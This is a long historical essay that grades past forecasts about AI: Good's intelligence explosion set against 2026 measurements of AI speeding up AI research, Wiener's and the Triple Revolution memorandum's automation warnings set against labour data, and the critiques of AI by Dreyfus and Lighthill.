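All three of Good's predicted dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. In 2005, someone who judged him by those dates would have had good reason to ignore him, but would also have dismissed his account of how machines could overtake their makers.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, argued that even if the chance of a machine overtaking its makers soon was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too early to consider it. He called for an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed".

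They had not been discussed thoroughly. AI researchers circulated the paper in 1972, but lukeprog's timeline of new ideas about AI risk has only two entries between 1970 and 1980: a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might save the human race or make it redundant, and a novel about a computer worm. The timeline leaves out anything that repeated older ideas, so it is not a full record of what people said.

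Good's proposal may have drawn little response partly because he published it in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which few people who built AI systems are likely to have consulted. The same article also covered the history of computers, thirteen generations of hardware and a scheme for "press-button peace".

The cases of Turing and Good give little support to the strong form of the filtering claim, since neither was an outsider whom institutions refused to hear. The BBC gave Turing airtime, and Good became a professor at Virginia Tech on a higher salary than the university's president. Apart from Bowden's remark, surviving records from these years contain little response to Good, dismissive or otherwise.

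### Did Good come to expect extinction?

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Writers on AI risk sometimes report that Good later reversed this view. Their evidence is a biographical note he wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

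In the note, Good refers to himself in the third person. He says he wrote the sentence "during the Cold War" and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

So the report is mostly right, though "suspects" is weaker than "expects". Barrat overstates the change by presenting the note as a late reversal. Good had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes in 1959, and he later changed his mind about which was more likely.

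### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Until recently nobody could test Good's central claim, because no machine contributed much to designing its successor. In 2026 several groups measured how much AI was contributing to this work.

The evaluator METR had staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on an index combining benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models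 from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

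If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so work on algorithms must go three times as fast.

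That work needs both labour and computers for experiments, and AI adds only to the labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery in Cotra's simple economic model is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, or perhaps ten once the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

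These numbers are relevant to the old objection to Good. On Cotra's assumptions, ten times the labour has only doubled progress. That is consistent with steeply diminishing returns, but they have not cancelled the effect of the extra labour.

Anthropic's own figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), also of METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though some colleagues disagree. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported another of the company's measurements, which depends heavily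 on what counts as leading. Even by the company's count, people, or people and AI together, still led about three-quarters of the work.

In research, coding is easier to hand over than deciding which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the second skill separately in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

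The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores, they found that these had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

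The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback. Somebody else had chosen the problems, so the test did not measure skill at choosing them, which is a large part of research.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the pace keeps rising because each improvement brings on the next one sooner. A single doubling over one year could be the start of that or a one-off gain from good coding tools. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this pace is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. He also reports METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

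Even people who study the question closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Good thought machines would start to accelerate their own development once one of them surpassed people at everything. He was wrong about the order of events, because the acceleration has begun with machines that don't surpass people at everything. Anthropic writes of AI that designs its own successor without help, "We are not there yet".

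Some of the discussion he wanted by 1980 is now happening. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

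| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turing: once machines can think, they will soon outstrip people | Partly borne out |
| Turing: the machines will at some stage take control | Unresolved |
| Good: machines can be put to work designing better machines | Partly borne out |
| Good: this will cause an explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind | Unresolved |
| Good: the first ultraintelligent machine will use artificial neural circuitry | Partly borne out |
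| Good: such a machine will exist by 1978, around 1994 or by 2000 | Mistaken |
| Good: human survival depends on building one early | Mistaken |
| Good: being ready to switch off the power may not be enough | Unresolved |

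## The automation warnings and the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964

While Good was writing about machines more intelligent than any person, many Americans were more worried that computers would take their jobs. Wiener predicted in 1949 that factories would soon run without workers. In 1964 a committee of activists, academics and writers told President Lyndon Johnson in the Triple Revolution memorandum that machines were breaking the link between work and income. An official commission then studied the question for a year and disagreed, and it was right about the decade it was asked to consider.

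### Wiener's letter to the car workers' union

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, that a leading corporation had asked him for advice on automatic controls and that he had refused (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). He would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer that took readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, moved the machinery accordingly, and used more sensors to check the result. Since engineers could program it for different jobs, he wrote, it would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers out of the factories.

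Wiener knew that refusing would not help much, because somebody else would soon have the same idea. He suggested that the union might make such machines itself and keep the profits for workers. He would also support suppressing the idea if Reuther preferred that. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the working conditions of slaves.

Reuther telegraphed back that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet once the union finished negotiating with Ford. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post from a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI risk), quotes a later account that Wiener's approaches to union leaders frustrated him and never produced the planning he wanted. Managers paid more attention. According to TIME's *Come the Revolution*, Wiener went in three years from a "longhair" to a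 prophet whom hardheaded businessmen listened to, and a management society made him guest of honour at a dinner in Manhattan.

He also expected machines to take over the easier and more repetitive kinds of thinking, until people of average ability or less had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke".

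### The memorandum to President Johnson

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson an open memorandum. More than thirty people signed it, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and the student activist Tom Hayden. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the three men who prepared it: W. H. Ferry, of a think tank in California; the science writer Gerard Piel; and the economist Robert Theobald. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the memorandum's word for combining computers with automatic machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

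Its argument went roughly like this:

1. Computers and self-regulating machines together give "almost unlimited productive capacity" and need fewer and fewer workers.
2. Most people get their share of what the economy produces by earning wages.
3. So as machines replace workers, more and more people will be unable to buy what the machines make.
4. So the government must give people an income whether or not they have a job.

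The signers wanted everyone to have "an adequate income as a matter of right", a demand that Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* quotes critically. They also asked for public works, cheap housing, union representation for the unemployed and some government restraint on how fast industry automated.

Some on the left thought the memorandum did not go far enough. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted its analysis but argued that capitalism could not resolve the paradox, since people need jobs to consume, while abundance comes from eliminating jobs. Martin Luther King used the phrase "triple revolution" in a sermon a few days before his murder in 1968.

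The argument is weakest in moving from the first step to the third. Industry had been replacing workers with machines for 150 years, and most of those workers had eventually found other jobs. Theobald (1964) argued in *Cybernation and Human Rights* that this history was no guide because cybernation was "something completely new". If he was wrong, the usual remedies for unemployment should still work, and the government was about to try one.

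### The commission's answer

In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress and told it to look ten years ahead. Congress was worried about unemployment, which had been high since the end of the Korean War, and did not create the commission simply to answer the memorandum. The commission rejected two extreme views. One, essentially the memorandum's, was that the country was close to a "glut of productivity" large enough to make paid work obsolete. The other was the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems.

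The fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the heads of Texas Instruments and Polaroid, and several union leaders, one of whom was Reuther. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, looked first at productivity. If machines were replacing people across the whole economy, output per hour of work should have been rising sharply. It had grown by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. This was a substantial change, since it cut the time output per hour took to double from 36 years to about 22. But without agriculture the postwar figure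 was only 2.5 per cent. Much of the acceleration had therefore happened on farms, where the new technology was mostly harvesters, fertiliser and insecticide.

The commission then estimated how fast output would have to grow to keep unemployment from rising. The required rate is the growth in productivity plus the growth in the labour force, minus any fall in working hours. For the years ahead, the commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 per cent a year (including government workers), the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent, and hours to fall by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent, so output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year. From 1953 to 1960 output had grown by 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment had risen. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. The commission blamed the earlier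 unemployment on weak demand, and calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise.

A better version of the automation argument is that computers make only uneducated workers unemployable. If so, extra spending should create jobs mainly for educated people. The big tax cut of 1964 tested this prediction. During 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It compared the labour market to a queue, in which a poor education puts people at the back but the level of demand determines how far back employers have to go to find workers.

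The commission acknowledged that this caused hardship. The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and too many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". The commission recommended an initial 500,000 public jobs for people who could not find other work and a floor under family incomes. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level. So it took the committee's main remedy seriously, because it thought the country was now rich enough to guarantee everybody a decent standard of living, but it rejected the forecast behind that remedy.

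Reuther accepted the analysis too. He and four other members added a comment that the report lacked the necessary "tone of urgency", but they agreed that the problems of the next decade could be solved economically and thought the real obstacles were political.

The New York Review of Books was less impressed. It wrote that the commission's job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment" and pointed out that only two of the members were economists. That is a reasonable worry about any official inquiry, but this one included both union leaders whose members stood to lose their jobs and businessmen who made electronics. Their agreement on the main finding is hard to explain by either side's interests. The commission judged the forecast false after studying it, and published its reasons.

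### Why the forecast failed

| Year | US unemployment, annual average |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 5.5% |
| 1961 | 6.7% |
| 1964 | 5.2% |
| 1966 | 3.8% |
| 1969 | 3.5% |
| 1970 | 4.9% |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment was at its lowest of the decade in 1969, when the twenty-year period in Wiener's warning ended. The Bureau's figures also show that output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year over the 1960s, close to the trend the commission had measured, and that this growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. Bell later wrote that there had been "no spectacular jumps in productivity" and called the idea of a fully automated economy a "social-science fiction".

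The Vietnam War lowered unemployment in the late 1960s, because military spending created jobs and the draft took young men out of the labour market. But most of the fall in unemployment came before the war could have had much effect.

The forecast mainly failed to account for demand. The Wiener post illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky, who is better known for warning about superintelligence. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten of each. A machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog. If people still buy only ten of each, a third of the labour is idle. If they buy more, some workers move to making buns, and the same 30 units produce fifteen of each. The example assumes that people have the money to buy the extra food and that workers can change jobs easily. The commission argued that the government could help people have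 enough money to spend, as it did in 1964.

Some of the workers who moved took different kinds of jobs. Professional and technical workers rose from 6.6 per cent of the workforce in 1947 to 12.2 per cent in 1964. Some had jobs that the new machines had created, such as electronic technician, but many worked in schools, hospitals and local government, which were growing for other reasons. The commission expected that if unemployment was 3 per cent, 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, about 18 million more than in 1964. The actual number was nearly 86 million, during a severe recession.

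The technology also spread slowly. The commission cited a study of twelve innovations by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that an invention took about 14 years on average to reach its first commercial use, and then between one and 15 more years to be adopted by half the firms in the industry. In 1949 engineers could more or less build the machine Wiener had described, but he seems to have badly underestimated how long it would take to fill the country's factories with such machines.

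### Jobs and wages in 2026

The machines of 2026 can do much more than those of 1964, and there are some signs that they are affecting employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a new nonprofit called RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, a gap of 4 to 5 per cent, than it would have if growth had continued at the pace of 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think that employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

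The estimate assumes that the old trend would have roughly continued without AI. The researchers mention two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. RAISE US also has a reason to take the problem seriously, since it was founded to retrain workers. Its partners include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). In this case, companies with a large stake in AI are associated with a warning about it.

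Some of the better evidence concerns young people. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by how exposed they are to AI. For the most exposed new graduates, initial employment is down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them take jobs in lower-paying sectors. But graduates' prospects were getting worse before language models existed. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised by All4Ed (2026), found that young graduates' advantage over people who left education after high school is the smallest since the late 1970s. The main cause is a decades-long decline in how quickly graduates find jobs.

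Another study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people ask Claude to do to sort 321 occupations by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023, but employment did not detectably change. The lowest-paid workers lost most and the best-paid showed no significant effect, which does not fit well with the idea that office careers are vanishing. The data stop in 2025, so they would miss any effect that began this year.

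Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of what American employers pay their workers. That is too small to explain much of any fall in labour's share of national income. The share began to decline around 1980, so a further fall would have to be steep to be good evidence of AI's effect.

### Early or wrong?

Martin Ford argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the committee's forecast was premature rather than wrong. People can defend almost any failed forecast this way, so the defence should count only under certain conditions.

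The forecast in "The Triple Revolution" was early to the extent that it failed for reasons time could remove, such as the slow spread of new technology and the inability of 1964 computers to do most jobs. But the committee also thought that displaced workers would have nowhere to go, even though higher demand and new kinds of work were already absorbing them. That was a mistake about how economies work, and it would still be a mistake if machines took most of the jobs in 2040.

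A commenter on the Wiener post offers a better defence of Wiener. If a machine can do anything that a person of average intelligence can do, for less than that person needs to live on, then it can also make the buns, and higher demand will only lead to more machines. The logic seems right to me, and Wiener's remark about having nothing to sell implies the same argument. But no such machine exists yet, and his letter to Reuther was about assembly lines.

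The other condition is that the evidence looks different from that of an ordinary slump, which the commission's methods could still test. If AI were doing to the economy what the committee described, output per hour should grow much faster than the 3.2 per cent a year of the postwar period while employment falls, and nothing like that has happened yet. The missing jobs should also stay missing when demand is strong. If firms start hiring junior office workers again once interest rates fall and spending picks up, the gap was more like the unemployment of the late 1950s. People who cannot find one kind of work should also have trouble finding any, which is hard to reconcile with 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere.

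Another commenter on the Wiener post defends his failed forecast by replacing the unemployment rate with the share of American men who are working or looking for work, which fell from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent. The post's author replies that men now study for longer and live longer after they retire, and that far more women work. The fall is real, but longer retirements do not amount to the depression Wiener predicted.

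Without a time limit, no evidence could count against the forecast, because after any year of full employment, one could still say the crisis was coming. The forecast would also be useless to a government, which has to decide what to do this year. A fair limit can come from the warning itself. Wiener gave ten to twenty years. The committee gave no date, but it told Johnson that the revolution was already under way and asked him to act at once. Twenty years would be a generous limit for its forecast, and more than sixty have passed.

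The commission looked only ten years ahead, so its success in the 1960s is not evidence that AI will leave employment unaffected.

| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wiener: automatic factories will cause a crisis of unemployment within ten to twenty years | Mistaken |
| Wiener: machines will devalue the brain's simpler and more routine decisions | Partly borne out |
| Wiener: people of average ability will have nothing to sell that anyone will buy | Unresolved |
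| The committee: cybernation is already breaking the link between jobs and income | Mistaken |
| The committee: machines will give almost unlimited output with very few workers | Unresolved |
| The commission: no sharp break in technical progress is likely before the mid-1970s | Borne out |
| The commission: enough demand can offset the jobs that technology removes in that period | Borne out |

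## Hubert Dreyfus, James Lighthill and the warning that AI would stall, 1965 to 1973

The Triple Revolution committee expected far too much of the computers of 1964. In December 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the opposite warning, that AI research was stalling and that digital computers would never do much of what the field's founders had promised. AI researchers mostly ignored or ridiculed him. Seven years later the mathematician James Lighthill gave a similar warning to the main funder of British university science, and Britain soon cut most of its funding for basic AI research. Both men were right that progress would be slow in the years that followed, but Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could eventually do.

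### What the founders promised

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. He also predicted that, within the same period, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw added that this would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

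One of the best-known examples of early AI hype is Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that people who quote this line leave out a qualification. Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. But the qualification is about which jobs would be profitable to automate, and it leaves the technical forecast about as bold as it was.

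A quotation in *Life* magazine in 1970 is much more doubtful. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at once and later called it "made up". Darrach also wrote that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months without instructions, and he misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". But nobody can be sure what Minsky believed in 1970. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing a more cautious estimate, four to 400 years, is from 1981.

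Not everyone in computing shared the optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961 Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

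### Dreyfus on the signs of stagnation

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the promises made for AI with the results in four areas. Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, usually found quick success on easy cases followed by very little further progress. The paper grew out of a talk he gave at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that had issued many of Newell and Simon's papers.

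In game playing, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In problem solving, an early program of theirs had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic book, but by 1962 Newell admitted that most problems in organising such programs remained unsolved. In language translation, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million and had mainly learned how complicated language is. In pattern recognition, one researcher had promised in 1957 that in about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance, but by 1963 an expert foresaw only machines that could read very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

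Dreyfus also checked claims of success. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was an elementary one, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus of Alexandria had published the same proof in about 300 AD. Dreyfus also objected to counting any step towards the goal as progress, writing that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

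### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus thought the four areas had a common difficulty, which was that people solve such problems with abilities the programs did not have.

One of the human abilities that Dreyfus thought programs lacked was what he called fringe consciousness. A chess player in one of Simon's studies began by saying "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". Dreyfus argued that the rest of the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had drawn his attention to that piece. The player had found it without checking every piece in turn, whereas a program had to list possibilities, which multiply quickly. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means considering 729 million lines of play. Programmers used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to cut the list, but these rules will sometimes discard the best move.

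People can also tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned logic proofs by ignoring minor steps, but they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus argued that a program that did the sorting would need another program to identify what mattered, and so on without end.

The remaining ability was tolerance of ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings depend on that word. A machine that must settle each word's exact meaning before using it therefore faces a circular problem. People leave most meanings vague and make them only as precise as the situation requires.

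Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four kinds:

| Kind of activity | His examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, where meaning doesn't matter | Mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Open-ended and dependent on context | Riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | None |
| Simple and formal | Tic-tac-toe, theorems that a fixed procedure can settle | Good |
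| Complex and formal | Chess, go, theorems that no fixed procedure can settle | Slight |

Dreyfus conceded that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought that solving even those for the simplest reaction would take far too long. He concluded that machines for open-ended tasks would have to be computers "of an entirely different sort". He recommended that people and computers work together until somebody invented such machines. In chess, for example, a player could choose the promising part of the board while a computer worked through the possible moves.

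### Papert's rebuttal and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, wrote the longest reply to Dreyfus in a January 1968 memo that he marked as a draft. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accuses Dreyfus of getting his facts "almost always wrong" and of declaring impossible what a beginner could program. He says he is not debating Dreyfus's conclusions, because they are banal and his maiden Aunt Agatha holds them too. He objects that people praised Dreyfus's paper because they liked its conclusions.

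Papert also had serious arguments. He said that Dreyfus tended to think of the most obvious method, show that it would fail, and conclude that no method could work. Dreyfus also relied on how thinking feels, which Papert considered poor evidence of how a machine must do it, or even of how the brain does. Finally, Papert argued that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This third point has held up best. By the mid-2010s, according to a comparison Muehlhauser cites, a Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast as the computer in Minsky's bet.

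Papert denied that the field had stalled, writing "There is no stagnation". His favourite evidence was a chess game between Dreyfus and MacHack VI, a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, who gave it fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of chess. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, it played far better than its predecessors. The blog CASTAC recounts that Dreyfus accepted an invitation to play it and lost. Papert's memo has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one called "Nor Can Dreyfus".

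Papert says that the machine won "effortlessly". According to *MacHack Attack* on chess.com, however, Dreyfus found a move that threatened the program's queen, and the program escaped only by giving check repeatedly until it could force an exchange. Greenblatt later said that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. According to CASTAC, Dreyfus had believed that a computer could not beat even a child, but in his 1965 paper he claimed only that a child had beaten one program and that no program yet played amateur chess. MacHack made the claim about amateur chess out of date within two years. The game had no bearing on translation or general problem solving, where Dreyfus had better evidence of stagnation.

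Apart from Papert, AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus's paper, and Muehlhauser found that those who did often misrepresented it. Muehlhauser had expected to side with them because he doubted that a philosopher with a dissertation on Heidegger would have much to teach computer scientists. After reading the paper, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus had some support at the time. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard pioneer of machine translation who had lost faith in it, called Dreyfus's work a "penetrating analysis".

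### Lighthill's survey

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, and Edinburgh University was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. He knew little about AI and spent two months on the review.

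Lighthill's opinion was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archival records to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, a view that would have inclined him against much of AI anyway.

The council published Lighthill's survey with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and building robots, which he described as a "bridge" between the other two. The bridge included most work on general problem solving, as well as programs that played chess or used language. He thought automation and brain modelling had achieved something, though less than people had hoped, and that the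 bridge had largely failed. He also doubted that AI was a coherent field.

Like Dreyfus, Lighthill blamed AI's slow progress on the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program had to consider. Programs worked only when their makers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, so most of the intelligence came from the programmer. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player. He admired a recent program by Terry Winograd that discussed toy blocks in English, but expected its method to fail on any larger subject. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He agreed with those who thought that general systems able to learn and to use a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate about what might come later.

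Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied that the supposed bridge was the core of the subject, because it studied how any mechanism could be intelligent. He agreed that blind search was hopeless but saw no evidence that better heuristics would fail too, and he called Lighthill's doubt about them almost "an act of faith". The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill.

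So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, although he worked in AI at Edinburgh. He had less to lose from the report than his job suggests. He was interested in using computers to understand the mind, which Lighthill favoured, and *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes friction between him and the department's founder, Donald Michie, whose plans suffered from the report.

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, thought "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed". But in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he also conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions that turned out wrong. He had bet £250 on better computer chess by 1978, and wrote that he would not be extremely surprised to lose.

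### How far the stall confirmed them

In Britain, academic confidence in AI collapsed for almost a decade, and the next large programme came only after a review in 1982. Lighthill had predicted that general AI research would lose prestige and then money, but this British decline is poor evidence that he forecast well, because his own report helped to cause it.

The United States is a better test of Lighthill's forecast. By the mid-1970s most researchers there had realised that human-level AI was much harder than they had thought. The AI historian Daniel Crevier writes that at the end of the decade the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" than it had ten years before. The narrow expert systems of the 1980s also fit the forecast. Lighthill was less accurate in predicting that AI would break up into separate applied fields. Much of it did specialise, but researchers kept the name and the ambition,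 and neural networks later gave most of the specialities a common method.

### Digital computers and open-ended problems

Dreyfus's stronger claim set limits on what digital computers could ever do, and machines have since exceeded them. Language models, which run on digital computers, translate, answer riddles and cope with ambiguous sentences. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which belongs to a part of mathematics where no fixed procedure can settle every question. Dreyfus would have left the choice of a promising approach to the human partner, but in the *TasteVal* tests a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

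Dreyfus's defenders can answer that he was criticising programs whose makers wrote out the rules, not language models, which learn from examples. Muehlhauser reads him in much this way, saying that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his time.

Parts of the paper support this reading. Dreyfus quotes Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions", which is a good description of a neural network. A language model also represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts them based on the surrounding words. It doesn't settle the meaning of one word before going on to the next, and nobody gives it a list of what is relevant.

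Dreyfus knew about programs that learned. He discussed Samuel's checkers player and a pattern recogniser that generated and tested its own features, though he dismissed the recogniser as "brute-force enumeration". He also wrote that the machines he was hoping for "could not be digital computers", so he was probably objecting to digital computers themselves and not just to how they were programmed.

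Dreyfus's mistake seems to lie in his concession about simulating the brain. He considered two ways for a digital computer to be intelligent: following explicit steps like those a person might report, or solving the equations of brain chemistry. He had good reasons to think that neither would work soon. Today's models use a method in between. They simulate a network of very simplified neurons without hand-written rules or the equations of brain chemistry, but they need the enormous computers that Papert said Dreyfus had ignored.

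Learning doesn't explain the chess result either. Newborn (2020), in *The Laughing is Over*, gives annual computer tournaments much of the credit for the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, relied mainly on very fast search and on chess knowledge that people had given it. Dreyfus had thought such counting out would never be enough. McCarthy had made a similar mistake, writing in his review that master-level chess would probably have to wait for programs that could handle general patterns.

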